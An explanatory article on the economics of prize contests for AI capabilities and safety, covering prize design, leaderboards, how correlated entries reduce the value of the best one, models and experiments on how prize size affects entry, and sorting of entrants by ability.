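# Participation and variety of approach in prize contests for AI capabilities and safety

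## What is a prize contest, and why does variety among entries matter?

A prize contest is a competition in which a sponsor announces a problem and offers a reward to whoever solves it first or best. Governments have held such contests since at least the eighteenth century. *Federal Prize Competitions*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes one held by Napoleon's government, which offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for its armies. In 1809 the government paid Nicolas Appert for his method of heating and sealing food in airtight jars.

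Sponsors now run similar contests in artificial intelligence (AI), some rewarding more capable systems and others rewarding work that makes AI systems safer. In nearly all of these contests, entrants decide for themselves whether to take part and which methods to use. A sponsor who hopes for a hundred different approaches may therefore get a hundred versions of the same one. How often this happens, whether a larger prize makes it more or less likely, and how much it matters are separate questions, and researchers have studied some much more than others.

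### Prizes, grants and patents

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for solving a stated problem. A Nobel Prize, by contrast, honours past work that nobody specified beforehand. In her research review *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Heidi Williams calls the first kind "targeted" and the second "blue-sky". An open-entry contest is open to anyone eligible, and entrants usually cover their own expenses. Eligibility rules can exclude many people. To win a US federal contest, for example, an individual must be a citizen or permanent resident, and a company must have its main place of business in the country.

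According to *Prize competitions*, a guide from the US General Services Administration, an agency that awards a grant or contract picks one organisation and pays it as the work proceeds, whereas an agency that runs a prize competition pays only the winners, and only for finished work. Economists call grants a "push" mechanism because they subsidise research in advance, and prizes a "pull" mechanism because they reward the result.

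Patents are also a pull incentive, because they give the inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention for a fixed period. The reward comes from customers, who pay more than the product costs to make, so some would-be customers go without. Shavell and van Ypersele compare patents with government rewards in a formal model, and point out that a reward avoids this monopoly but the government needs information to set it. Williams traces the point to a 1983 paper by Brian Wright. If researchers and the government both know what a project will cost and what it will be worth, a prize or contract can do better than a patent. That advantage may disappear if researchers know more and the government must fix its terms before it finds out, because patents leave firms to screen out low-value projects themselves.

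Sponsors may also not know which method will work. A grantmaker can fund ten teams and require each to use a different method. A prize sponsor can't require that variety, but it doesn't have to choose a method in advance. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Obama administration claimed this as a benefit of prizes, since an agency can set an ambitious goal without predicting which team or approach will succeed. GSA adds that contests suit problems with many possible solutions, including ones the agency has not thought of, and that they can attract people from outside the field.

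Much of this case rests on variety, because it assumes that entrants will bring approaches the sponsor would not have picked. Whether they do depends partly on what economists call sorting, the effect of a prize on who enters, as distinct from its effect on how hard entrants work. The Congressional Research Service also acknowledges that information on how well federal prizes work is limited.

### How contests pay and how they pick winners

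Some sponsors give the whole reward to the best entry, a rule called winner-take-all, and others split it over several places. Theory gives some support to splitting, even for a sponsor who cares only about the top entry. *Crowdsearch* (2023) summarises a model by Ghosh and Kleinberg in which people know the quality of what they could submit and decide whether entering is worth the cost. With the total prize fixed, a certain number of equal prizes attracts the most participants and so produces the best top entry. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014), from the same line of theory, shows that the best entry under winner-take-all has an expected quality of at least one third of what the ideal contest would elicit, though this is a weak, worst-case guarantee.

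A sponsor must also decide whether to pay if the entries disappoint. A guaranteed prize goes to the best entry, however weak, while a threshold prize is paid only if an entry reaches a stated level. Williams describes a $30 million prize that a group of US electric utilities offered in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short and the utilities never paid out. A demanding threshold protects the sponsor's money, but it can also leave a prize permanently unclaimed. No one won a $1 million Rockefeller Foundation prize for a diagnostic test that had to be 99 percent accurate and cost under 25 cents per use, among other requirements.

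Contests also differ in whether entries are ranked by a fixed measure (scored contests) or by people (judged contests). Scored contests usually follow the format described by Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, in which entrants develop their methods on a public dataset and the organisers score the predictions against a hidden test set. Two entries with the same score count equally, even if one is the first to use its approach and the other is the fortieth to use a familiar one. Judges can reward novelty if the rules instruct them to.

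One current contest combines most of these rules. The ARC Prize Foundation runs yearly contests on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* for 2026 offers three pots of money:

- $275,000 in progress prizes, shared over eight places according to score
- a $275,000 grand prize for the best written account of a solution, rated on six criteria
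- a $150,000 bonus for the first eligible solution to reach 85% accuracy

The sister contest relies much more on a score threshold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* guarantees $150,000 for top scores and milestones, but reserves $700,000 for a perfect score and carries that money over to the next contest if nobody earns it.

Scored contests usually keep two rankings, which are defined in *Understanding the leaderboard*, a guide for entrants on the AI company Hugging Face's contest platform. The public leaderboard uses one part of the test data and is visible throughout the contest. The private leaderboard uses the rest, stays hidden until the end, and decides the final ranking. Contests split the data because entrants who submit repeatedly can tune their work to the part they get scores on. *The Ladder* (2015) reports many complaints about this from users of Kaggle, the best-known platform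 for machine-learning contests, who found some public scores well above the final ones.

Hiding the data does not entirely solve the problem, because each reported score leaks a little information about the answers. By 2024, for example, the organisers of ARC had reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks (*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, 2026).

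Sponsors usually offer a capability prize for a system that performs some task better than existing systems. They often measure the improvement with a hidden test, so they can state in advance what will win. They usually offer a safety prize for work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm or makes their failures easier to find, such as a new test, a training method or an analysis of an open research problem. Much of this work has no agreed measure, so sponsors often have to rely on judges.

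Much of the competition in AI has no sponsor. In a benchmark race, researchers or companies compete for the best score on a shared test, and the reward is mostly reputation, publication, funding or customers.

### When are two entries the same?

An approach is the basic method by which an entry tries to solve the problem. Execution is everything else, such as model size, data cleaning and tuning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to that year's contest on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% with a neural network. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), works on the same puzzles without a neural network. It searches for short, human-readable rules that reproduce the examples. These two systems take different approaches,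 whereas two teams that train similar networks on different amounts of data share an approach and differ only in execution.

It is not always easy to separate variety of tools from variety of ideas, and convenient measures can capture the wrong one. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, count about 95% of the public notebooks on Kaggle as written in Python. Most notebooks therefore share a programming language, but two Python programs can use completely different ideas.

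Convergence means that entrants use similar approaches, for whatever reason. Herding is convergence that arises because entrants copy one another or because the prize rules reward the common choice, even when a variety of approaches would serve the sponsor better.

A contest may fill up with similar entries for any of three reasons. One method may really be best for the problem, in which case entrants will arrive at it independently. Entrants may copy last year's winner, shared code or whoever leads the public ranking. Or the rules may make the common method the better choice for each entrant, including those who have copied nobody. The finished entries can look alike in all three cases, so counting methods will not show which explanation is right. More helpful evidence would show when entrants switched methods and what they could see at the time, how contests on the same problem turned out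 under different rules, and how well the rare methods did when somebody tried them.

### The best of many attempts

A sponsor who will use only the best entry wants that entry to be as good as possible, and the average quality of the entries doesn't matter.

*Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) sets out a 1999 model by Fullerton and McAfee that treats effort as the number of ideas an entrant draws from a common pool. Let H(x) be the probability that a single idea has quality x or lower. The best of E independent ideas has quality x or lower only if all of them do, which has probability H(x)^E. The chance that at least one idea clears a threshold ρ is therefore 1 − H(ρ)^E. If each idea has a 1% chance of clearing the threshold, ten independent ideas give the sponsor a 9.6% chance of success and a hundred give 63%. But if the hundred ideas are really the same idea, the chance is still 1%.

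Most contests fall between full independence and exact duplication. To model these, suppose each entry's quality is drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected quality of the best entry is then about 1.16 for 5 independent entries, 1.54 for 10, and 2.51 for 100.

Now let every pair of entries have correlation r. One can write the quality of entry i as

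X_i = √r · C + √(1 − r) · U_i

where C is a component that all entries share and U_i belongs to entry i alone, with C and all the U_i independent standard normal draws. One may think of C as how well the common approach happens to suit the problem, and of U_i as how well entrant i carried it out. The shared component adds the same amount to every entry, so it cannot affect which one is best:

max X_i = √r · C + √(1 − r) · max U_i

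Because C averages zero, the expected best is the figure for independent entries multiplied by √(1 − r). *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) uses the same step in a related problem, where a shock common to all candidates drops out of the expected maximum.

| Correlation r | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Independent entries that match 100 |
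|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.77 | about 16 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.25 | about 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.79 | about 3 |

At a correlation of 0.75 between entries, a hundred entrants are worth about as much to the sponsor as six who work independently, even though all hundred spend their own time and pay for their own computing.

Williams reports that many observers fear large prizes will set off races that duplicate effort, while Kremer and Glennerster reply that pursuing many leads at once often helps. Both can be right, because the more independent a new entry's quality is of the others', the more it adds a new lead rather than a duplicate.

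### What the calculation assumes

The figures depend on strong assumptions, including a bell curve, which matters a great deal if breakthroughs are rare and large. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias* constructs a case in which one candidate, chosen at random, lands far above all the others. With 100 entries, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation between entries, its formula gives an expected best of 9.9, against 2.51 under the bell curve. The figures also assume that every pair of entries has the same correlation, whereas real contests tend to have clusters of similar entries and a few unlike the rest.

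The sponsor must also be able to recognise the best entry. Stolovitzky and colleagues observe that more participation makes a problem more likely to be solved, but that hundreds of submissions weaken the statistical evidence for any one of them, because someone will score well by luck.

A sponsor can also use more than one entry. Case and Danger combined their rule-searching program with NVARC's network and report a score of 31.53% on the leaderboard of the 2026 contest. They conclude that the combination beats either part alone. The result is suggestive, because systems built on different approaches may fail on different puzzles. But the gap between 31.53% and NVARC's 24.03% does not measure the gain, because NVARC's score was a final private one and the 2026 contest is still running.

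Perhaps the most important assumption is that average quality stays at zero. If entrants converge on a method because it is better, average quality rises. With 100 entries and a correlation of 0.75, it would have to rise by about 1.25 standard deviations to make up for the lost variety. Average quality might also change with the number of entrants, if having more rivals makes each one work harder or less hard.

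Finally, the example assumes a fixed number of entries, but a sponsor with more money may hope to attract more. Going from 10 entries to 100 raises the expected value of the best one by about 0.97 if the entries are independent, but by about 0.48 if their correlation is 0.75.

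## Does a larger prize bring more entrants?

A larger prize usually brings more entrants, but their number grows much more slowly than the prize. A simple economic model gives one reason for this and a benchmark to compare the measurements against.

### Entry until the profit runs out

Suppose a sponsor offers a prize V, and each entrant's chance of winning is its share of everything the entrants spend. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980. An entrant who spends x, against rivals who together spend S, can expect a profit of

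V · x/(x + S) − x

One more dollar of spending adds V · S/(x + S)² to expected winnings, so the entrant goes on spending until that gain falls to one dollar. With n equal entrants, S is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

V · (n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, so x = V(n − 1)/n²

Each entrant wins V/n on average. Subtracting what it spends leaves

V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n²

Now add a cost c that everyone must bear just to take part, such as the time it takes to read the rules and prepare the data. Newcomers keep arriving while V/n² is greater than c, so entry stops near

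n = √(V/c)

If the entry cost c is $100, a $10,000 prize supports 10 entrants and a $1 million prize supports 100, so a prize 100 times larger draws only 10 times as many entrants. The rest of the extra money goes into what entrants spend to compete with one another. Each of the 10 spends $900 on top of the entry cost, while each of the 100 spends $9,900. If entrants could not outspend one another and each paid $100 for an equal chance, people would keep entering until V/n fell to c, and the two prizes would draw 100 and 10,000 entrants.

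On this model, a sponsor has to multiply the prize by a hundred to go from 10 entries to 100, the increase valued in the previous section.

The model leaves out other reasons people enter contests, such as learning, building a reputation, or enjoying the problem. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) examines 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of $30,489 and an average of 894 players, or about $34 per player. That is poor pay for weeks of data science, so most of these players probably entered for something besides the money.

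Such benefits effectively lower the cost of entry. If they are worth $75 to everyone, the net cost falls from $100 to $25, and the $10,000 prize supports 20 entrants instead of 10. Anyone who values them at more than $100 will enter whatever the prize is, so if most potential entrants are like this, a larger prize will hardly change how many enter.

The model also assumes that entrants are equally able. In practice, a bigger prize may make strong entrants work so much harder that weaker entrants' chances of winning fall proportionally more than the prize rises.

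### An experiment on Taskcn

Sponsors tend to offer more for harder problems, so comparing large-prize and small-prize contests confuses the effect of money with that of difficulty. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* by setting rewards at random. In June 2009 they posted 148 tasks (120 translations and 28 small programming problems) on Taskcn, a Chinese site where anyone can submit a solution to a job and usually only one person is paid. Some tasks offered 100 yuan (about $15), the median for such jobs on the site, and others 300 yuan (about $44).

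Tripling the reward raised the average number of submissions per task from 27 to 35 for translation and from 4 to 6 for programming. Both differences are statistically significant, and because assignment was random, they are hard to attribute to anything but the reward.

Many of the extra entries were invalid, however. Of the 3,671 translations submitted, only 533 were valid, and the rest were machine translations or copies of earlier submissions. After adjusting for task difficulty and posting date, the researchers estimate that the higher reward brought about 10 more translations per task, of which 7 were invalid and 3 valid. Valid entries grew faster in proportion because there were so few of them at the lower reward (roughly 4 per task, compared with 6 at the higher reward).

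The result contradicts part of the researchers' theory. In their model, a larger reward leads rivals to produce better work, which exactly cancels the attraction of the extra money if the sponsor sets no minimum quality. Participation should therefore not have changed. They suggest that the model fails because it assumes people are indifferent to risk. It also lacks the fixed cost of entry that makes prize size matter in the free-entry model.

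In a second part of the experiment, the researchers posed as a user and submitted an excellent translation early. The total number of submissions did not change significantly, but the number of valid ones fell by about 1.3 per task. People who do the work themselves apparently consider whether they can win, unlike those who paste text into a translation program and have little to lose by entering.

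The experiment's rewards were tiny, so it is a poor guide to how prize size affects entry between $10,000 and $1 million. Users could also choose among dozens or hundreds of open tasks, so a better-paid task may have drawn entrants away from others. One sponsor can still benefit from raising its prize, but if every sponsor on a platform tripled its rewards, total participation would probably rise by less than the experiment suggests.

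### Contests where the sponsor chose the prize

In *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*, DiPalantino and Vojnovic model how people choose among many contests with different rewards. They conclude that participation rises roughly with the logarithm of the reward, so each doubling of the reward adds about the same number of people. Data from Taskcn, where sponsors set the prizes themselves, fit this pattern better when limited to more experienced users.

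Liu, Hatton and colleagues (2021), in *Is a large award truly attractive to solvers?*, find that across 5,342 programming contests, the number of participants first rises with the size of the award and then falls, so moderate awards draw the most people. The rise and fall are steeper in contests that have more awards or harder tasks.

This prediction is based on expectancy-value theory, which holds that people weigh how much they want a reward against how likely they think they are to get it. A larger award is more desirable but may also look harder to win. The advice is to choose a moderate award and then try slightly larger and smaller ones. This is sensible because sponsors chose the awards in these contests, so the peak of the curve may depend on which kinds of task they gave which awards.

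Kireyev (2015), in *Prize Allocation and Entry in Ideation Contests*, uses a different method, simulating what would have happened under other prizes. His data come from 181 contests on Tongal, a site where companies ask for advertising ideas of up to 140 characters. Total prizes ranged from $500 to $10,000, and each person could submit up to five ideas. For the simulations, Kireyev first estimates people's ability from how sponsors ranked the winning ideas. He then estimates the effort an idea takes from how many each person submitted, since someone who stopped at three presumably thought the third was worth the effort and a fourth was not.

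In simulations, a 20% larger prize raises the number of entrants by only 1.9% to 5.5% on average. The combined quality of the ideas, weighted by their authors' ability, rises by 10% to 14%. Most of the response comes from able people who submit more ideas, which reduces everyone else's chances of winning. The expected quality of the best idea rises by 1.1% to 1.5%, but this percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where zero is set on the model's quality scale.

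Other rules affected entry more than money did. When Kireyev limits each person to one idea, the number of entrants rises by 13% to 19%, because prolific competitors no longer crowd out the rest. But the sponsor receives about 60% fewer ideas, and the best one is weaker.

Kireyev's entry figures may be too low because he can only simulate entry by people who had already considered the contest, which he defines as entering or looking at its page more than once. An average contest had 193 entrants and 54 people who looked but did not enter, so simulated entry could not rise by more than about 28%, however large the prize. A much larger prize might attract publicity and bring in people who had never heard of the site, and the simulations cannot include them.

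An informal analysis of 144 Kaggle contests with cash prizes relates the logarithm of the number of submissions to the logarithm of the reward, with an initial coefficient of 0.39. But Kaggle was growing quickly during these years, and later contests drew more submissions regardless of the reward. Adjusting for the date, contest length and daily submission limit lowers the coefficient to 0.17. The analyst reads this as 17% more submissions for each doubling of the reward, but because both quantities are logarithms, the correct figure is 2^0.17 − 1, or about 12.5%. Even this figure is rough, because the analysis doesn't adjust for how hard the problems were.

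The free-entry model gives a common standard for these results:

| Setting | Change in prize | What the researchers counted | Increase | Free-entry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskcn translations (experiment) | tripled | submissions | about 30% | 73% |
| Taskcn programming (experiment) | tripled | submissions | about 50% | 73% |
| Tongal (simulation by Kireyev) | up 20% | entrants | 1.9% to 5.5% | 9.5% |
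| Kaggle (informal regression) | doubled | submissions | about 12.5% | 41% |

In every row, the response is smaller than the model predicts, even though the model already predicts that the number of entrants grows much more slowly than the prize. On a common scale, the estimates suggest that a 10% larger prize brings between 1% and 4% more entrants or submissions. Non-monetary motives and unequal ability would both reduce the response. These rates may not hold for prizes of a very different size, but at the Kaggle rate, a hundredfold increase in the prize would only slightly more than double the number of submissions.

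### Why do the results disagree?

Differences in task difficulty probably explain much of the disagreement. On Taskcn, building a website required more expertise than translation and paid more, with an average reward of 460 yuan compared with 137 yuan. Liu, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated the skill required for 157 Taskcn jobs. Better-paid jobs required more skill, and across the site there was little correlation between the reward and the number of submissions.

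The free-entry formula shows how differences in difficulty can hide the effect of prize money. Entry depends on V/c, the prize divided by the cost of entry, so if a problem is harder and the sponsor raises the prize to match, the number of entrants need not change. A $1 million prize supports 100 entrants when entry costs $100, but only 10 when entry costs $10,000. A $10,000 prize for an easier problem, with an entry cost of $100, also supports 10. If the cost of entry rises by a larger proportion than the prize, the larger prize will have fewer entrants.

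The inverted U in the 5,342 programming contests could arise this way. Liu, Hatton and colleagues account for task difficulty, but any difficulty their measure misses would still make large awards look unattractive. The largest prizes are also the most likely to be offered for unusual problems.

A large prize may also lead people to expect strong rivals, and this would be a real effect of the money. The drop in valid translations on Taskcn after a good early entry shows that strong competition can put people off. A 2010 study by Nikolay Archak found that highly rated contestants on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, tend to register early, which deters others from entering. If people expect a big prize to attract such rivals, some will stay away before anyone has registered. The next section covers whether larger prizes do attract abler entrants.

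Researchers also measure participation in different ways. An average translation task on Taskcn had 1,830 page views, 46 registrations, 31 submissions and 5 valid translations, and a larger reward may not affect all of these equally. The 2025 ARC Prize contest likewise had about ten times as many entries as teams. Submissions can rise because more people enter or because the same people try more often. A sponsor who wants many different approaches gains more from new entrants, since one team's successive submissions are likely to be similar.

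Submission counts also reflect the length and rules of a contest. In data that Lemus and Marshall compiled, the ten best teams in the $500,000 Heritage Health Prize made 2,687 submissions over two years. The ten best teams in a $40,000 contest for Home Depot made 2,884 in about three months.

Some of these results may be compatible. If entry rises with prize size and then falls, a study of small prizes alone will find that more money brings more entrants. The Taskcn experiment compared the median reward with one at the 90th percentile for similar jobs, so it can't show what happens with larger prizes. It provides the strongest evidence that prize size affects entry, because it assigned rewards at random. The evidence for large prizes is much weaker, and the claim that they reduce entry rests on data in which prize size and difficulty are hard to separate.

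### Does it matter when the sponsor pays?

A sponsor with a fixed budget can also pay some of it before the contest ends. Most Kaggle contests reward only the final ranking, and Lemus and Marshall argue that this discourages people in two ways. Early effort may earn nothing, because rivals have weeks left to overtake the leader. Later, when the top score is already high, the remaining entrants may see little chance of beating it. A prize for the interim leader encourages early submissions, but it leaves less money for the end and raises the score that later entrants must beat.

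To find out which effect is larger, Lemus and Marshall estimate a model from the submissions of the ten best teams in each of their 57 contests and simulate other ways of paying. One schedule pays whoever is leading at six evenly spaced dates, with shares that rise from 5% to 25% of the budget. It increases submissions by about 30% and the best score by 0.039 standard deviations compared with a single payment at the end. The sponsor could instead keep the original result and save an average of $14,355 per contest, nearly half the prize money. A slightly better design pays one prize to the first team past a set score and another to the final leader, but the sponsor must choose the target score well for each contest.

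The saving is not very impressive, because money has little effect on the best score in these simulations. With the six-date schedule, cutting the budget nearly in half lowers the best score by only 0.039 standard deviations.

More importantly, the simulations take the entrants and their arrival times as given. A sponsor can use them to learn how to get more submissions from ten strong teams that have already decided to compete, but not whether those teams, or anyone else, would have entered for half the money. Interim payments might also attract teams that cannot afford to work for long without income. The $100 million XPRIZE Carbon Removal competition set aside $1 million each for up to 15 teams after the first year.

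Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 405 students in 81 groups of five. The members of each group competed for 11 days on the same prediction problem for a total of $100. In some groups the final leader won the full amount. In the others the final leader won $70, and the remaining $30 went either to the leader at the end of day nine or to the first person whose prediction error fell below a set level, depending on the group.

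The target reduced the winning entry's error by about 0.05, against an average of 0.17. The prize for the leader on day nine produced no significant improvement, although one unusual group affected the average. Neither arrangement significantly changed the total number of submissions, though both seem to have shifted them towards the early days. The experiment therefore supports paying for a milestone, but not the simpler idea of paying whoever is ahead. It did not test entry, because the researchers fixed the size of every group.

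### A race with a very large prize

*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a competition with a prize larger than any sponsor could offer. Teams compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities instead of skill at particular tasks. The paper treats the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its own research but only the winner collects the prize. It concludes that only the most competitive teams will take part, and that there will probably never be many of them because AGI is difficult to build.

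This result is the opposite of what one might expect from the free-entry model with such an enormous V, because teams have unequal ability and the contest picks its winner differently. In a Tullock contest, even a team that spends little has some chance of winning, but in a standard all-pay contest, the team that gets furthest always wins.

A larger prize does not always bring more entrants. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, and one unit of progress costs team A $1 million, team B $2 million and team C $4 million. B will never go beyond 50 units, because that would cost more than the prize. In equilibrium, A and B each choose an unpredictable amount of progress between 0 and 50 units. C stays out because no amount of progress would earn it a profit. Making 10 units, for example, would cost it $40 million for a 12% chance of winning. If the prize were ten times as large, A and B would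 spend ten times as much and C would still stay out.

Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize, which rewards a result short of the final goal. Such a prize raises the quality of research and makes it more likely that some team will find the dominant AGI application. Kaggle sponsors would welcome a similar effect, but Naudé and Dimitri see it as a reason for more urgent public control, because they worry that the race will produce an AGI that is hostile or harmful to people.

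For the same reason, they want governments to make the race less attractive. They recommend taxing AI and using public procurement, in which the government commissions the work. These measures would reduce what the winner gains, raise the amount of research a team needs to compete, and encourage teams to cooperate. Lower winnings and higher costs would also reduce entry in the free-entry model, where halving V while doubling c cuts the number of entrants in half. But that calculation again assumes equal teams. If the teams are as unequal as A, B and C, a smaller prize would mainly reduce how much the leaders spend, and the same two would still compete.

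## Who enters for a larger prize, and how hard do they try in a crowded field?

A larger prize may bring better entries because it attracts more capable people (sorting) or because the same people work harder. A sponsor who confuses the two may overpay, since a larger prize that works only by sorting doesn't make people who would have entered anyway work harder.

### An experiment that separated sorting from effort

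*Incentives versus Sorting in Tournaments* (Leuven, Oosterbeek and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment with students in an introductory microeconomics course. Each student chose a tournament with a low, medium or high prize for the best score on the final exam. The researchers compared a treatment group, who competed for their chosen prize, with a control group, who did not.

Students chose their own tournaments, and those who chose large prizes may have been stronger to begin with, so higher scores in the large-prize tournaments don't show that larger prizes make students more productive. A better test compares treated and control students who chose the same prize, because they should be similar on average apart from the chance to win it. For example, if treated students average 75 in the high-prize tournament and 65 in the low-prize one, and the control groups also average 75 and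 65, the prizes have not changed the average scores.

Leuven and colleagues found no effect of competing on exam results, and in their working paper they attribute the apparent benefit of larger prizes entirely to sorting. An earlier version, *Incentives versus Sorting in Tournaments* (2008), reports that the only change was in attendance at the first class meeting after students learned whether they would compete.

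An exam is an unusual contest, because students already have good reasons to do well and will take it whether or not there is a prize. In most open-entry contests, nobody has to do any work, so money can affect effort more. In Kireyev's simulations of advertising contests, for example, most of the response to a larger prize comes from able people submitting more ideas. But those simulations assume that people weigh effort against expected winnings, which the exam experiment tested. The experiment gives good reason to distrust any comparison of large-prize and small-prize contests that ignores who chose to enter them.

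### Why able people may avoid the richest contest

The exam results suggest that stronger students chose larger prizes, but this need not happen in general. *The Ponds Dilemma* (Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, 2015) models a large population of people who each choose between two contests. If the alternative to a contest were a fixed sum, such as a salary, abler people would be more likely to enter. This no longer holds when the alternative is another contest.

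In the model, a person's measured performance is their ability plus a random error. Each contest gives a fixed number of equal prizes to its best performers, so winners must reach a certain standard. A larger prize attracts more people, which raises the standard.

Suppose one contest pays each winner $100,000 and has a standard of 2, while another pays $50,000 and has a standard of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, three people of different ability face these choices:

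| Ability | Chance of winning $100,000 | Chance of winning $50,000 | Expected winnings, larger prize | Expected winnings, smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 93% | 99% | $93,300 | $49,700 |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | $15,900 | $25,000 |
| −2 | 0.003% | 0.1% | $3 | $67 |

The most able person will probably win either contest, so they prefer the larger prize. The person with an ability of 1 does better in the smaller contest, because the larger prize is twice as big but their chance of winning it is less than a third as high. The weakest person can expect almost nothing from either and will probably choose for some other reason, such as which problem looks more interesting. A larger prize therefore attracts the best people, tends to put off those in the middle, and makes little difference to the weakest.

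"The middle" here means people who are unsure whether they can reach the standard. When prizes are scarce, the standard is high, so these people may be well above average in the general population. If a contest loses many of them and gains only a few exceptional people, the average ability of its entrants can fall. Morgan and colleagues show that raising a prize can have this effect.

A sponsor who will use only the best entry may not mind losing people of middling ability, since the very best still enter. But those who leave may be good enough to make an unfamiliar approach work, in which case the sponsor loses some useful variety. In the model, offering more prizes of the same value can bring them back, because it lowers the standard for winning, which helps people in the middle most. Paying everyone a larger fee for taking part attracts the strongest and the weakest but puts off the middle.

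These theoretical predictions depend on people knowing their own ability and having exactly two contests to choose from. The basic version also holds effort fixed, but Morgan and colleagues show that the results still hold when people choose their effort, provided the two contests are not too different.

Sorting by ability is harder to predict when there are only a few potential entrants. In *Splitting Tournaments*, Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw find that a model with few entrants can have several equilibria. In one, high-ability people compete for the high prize and everyone else competes for the low one. In others, people choose at random, so high-ability people may compete for the low prize while weaker people compete for the high one. This could matter for AI prizes that only a handful of teams can realistically win.

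### Outsiders, and people who cannot afford to enter

Both models treat ability as a single number, so they cannot represent someone who knows less about a field but has a useful idea from another one. Evidence about such people comes from InnoCentive, a company that posts firms' research problems for outside scientists to solve. Its rewards were typically between $10,000 and $50,000, according to *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008).

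Jeppesen and Lakhani, in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, examined 166 InnoCentive problems involving more than 12,000 scientists. The further a problem was from a scientist's field, the more likely that scientist was to provide a winning solution. The firms reviewed solutions without knowing who had sent them, so a preference for unusual candidates can't explain the result. Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that outsiders bring different perspectives and problem-solving methods.

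They also found that women did significantly better than men, which they relate to women's position at the edge of the scientific establishment. This result covers only the women who chose to enter. If women tend to enter only when they have an especially strong idea, those who enter will do well even though the contest loses good solutions from those who stay away.

The same problem affects the result about outsiders. Scientists chose which problems to work on, and a physicist who takes up a chemistry problem has presumably seen some way to solve it. Most of the firms had also tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories first, some for several years, so problems that specialists could easily solve were less likely to reach InnoCentive. The evidence supports inviting outsiders when specialists are stuck but does not show that outsiders are better in general.

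A prize that mainly attracts insiders may get many entries from people with similar training. In the best-of-many calculation, each extra entry added little when entries were closely correlated. The sponsor of such a prize might gain more by advertising the problem in other fields than by raising the prize.

Some outsiders will stay away because they can't afford the equipment or computing they need. Terwiesch and Xu's model includes a fixed cost of taking part. As this cost rises, fewer people enter, and when entrants differ in expertise, the least expert drop out first because everyone in the model faces the same cost. In an AI contest, however, a company that already owns thousands of processors may pay far less to enter than a university student with a better idea, so the cost may select for resources instead of expertise.

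Terwiesch and Xu conclude that a sponsor who benefits from open entry may gain by paying part of entrants' fixed costs. In the free-entry model from the previous section, covering three quarters of the entry cost doubles the number of entrants, as does quadrupling the prize.

### Why more rivals can mean less effort and a better winner

Each new rival reduces everyone else's chance of winning, and so what they can expect to gain from working harder. For this reason, economists using earlier models generally advised sponsors to restrict entry, in some cases to two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu add a benefit those models left out, the wider range of solutions that more entrants produce.

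In their model, the quality of a solution depends on the entrant's expertise, effort and luck, and how these combine varies with the type of project. The clearest case is what they call an ideation project, such as designing the next generation of office binder, where everyone is equally able but nobody knows which design the sponsor will like.

Suppose n people compete for a prize A, and each unit of effort costs c. An entrant who puts in effort e adds k · ln e to the quality of the solution, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail, and s measures its spread. The chance that entrant i wins is then

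e_i^(k/s) / (e_1^(k/s) + … + e_n^(k/s))

If everyone chooses the same effort e, one more unit of effort adds A(k/s)(n − 1)/(n²e) to an entrant's expected winnings. Entrants stop when that gain equals c, which gives

e = A · k · (n − 1)/(s · c · n²)

When the number of entrants rises from 10 to 100, (n − 1)/n² falls from 0.09 to 0.0099, so each entrant's effort falls by 89%. This lowers the quality of every entry by about 2.2k. But the luckiest entrant's expected luck is s · ln n above average, so it rises by about 2.3s. The best entry therefore improves if s is greater than about 0.96k, meaning that luck matters about as much as effort or more.

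If s were much smaller than this, a crowd of 100 would not form in the first place. Each person's expected profit, before any fixed cost, is

(A/n) · [1 − (k/s)(n − 1)/n]

With 100 entrants, this is positive only if s is greater than 0.99k. So whenever 100 people are willing to enter, the sponsor gets a better winning entry from 100 entrants than from 10. Terwiesch and Xu find that open entry is always best for ideation projects if the sponsor cares only about the top solution. It is not best if the sponsor cares only about the average solution, because lower effort makes every entry worse.

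In a trial-and-error project, entrants test many possible solutions and submit the best one they find. Terwiesch and Xu's example is a search for a pill that reduces grey hair. An entrant's chance of winning equals its share of all the experiments, so this is the Tullock contest from the previous section. Each entrant runs fewer experiments as the field grows, but the total still rises, and open entry is again best. But with the prize and the cost per experiment fixed, going from 10 entrants to 100 increases the total by only 10%.

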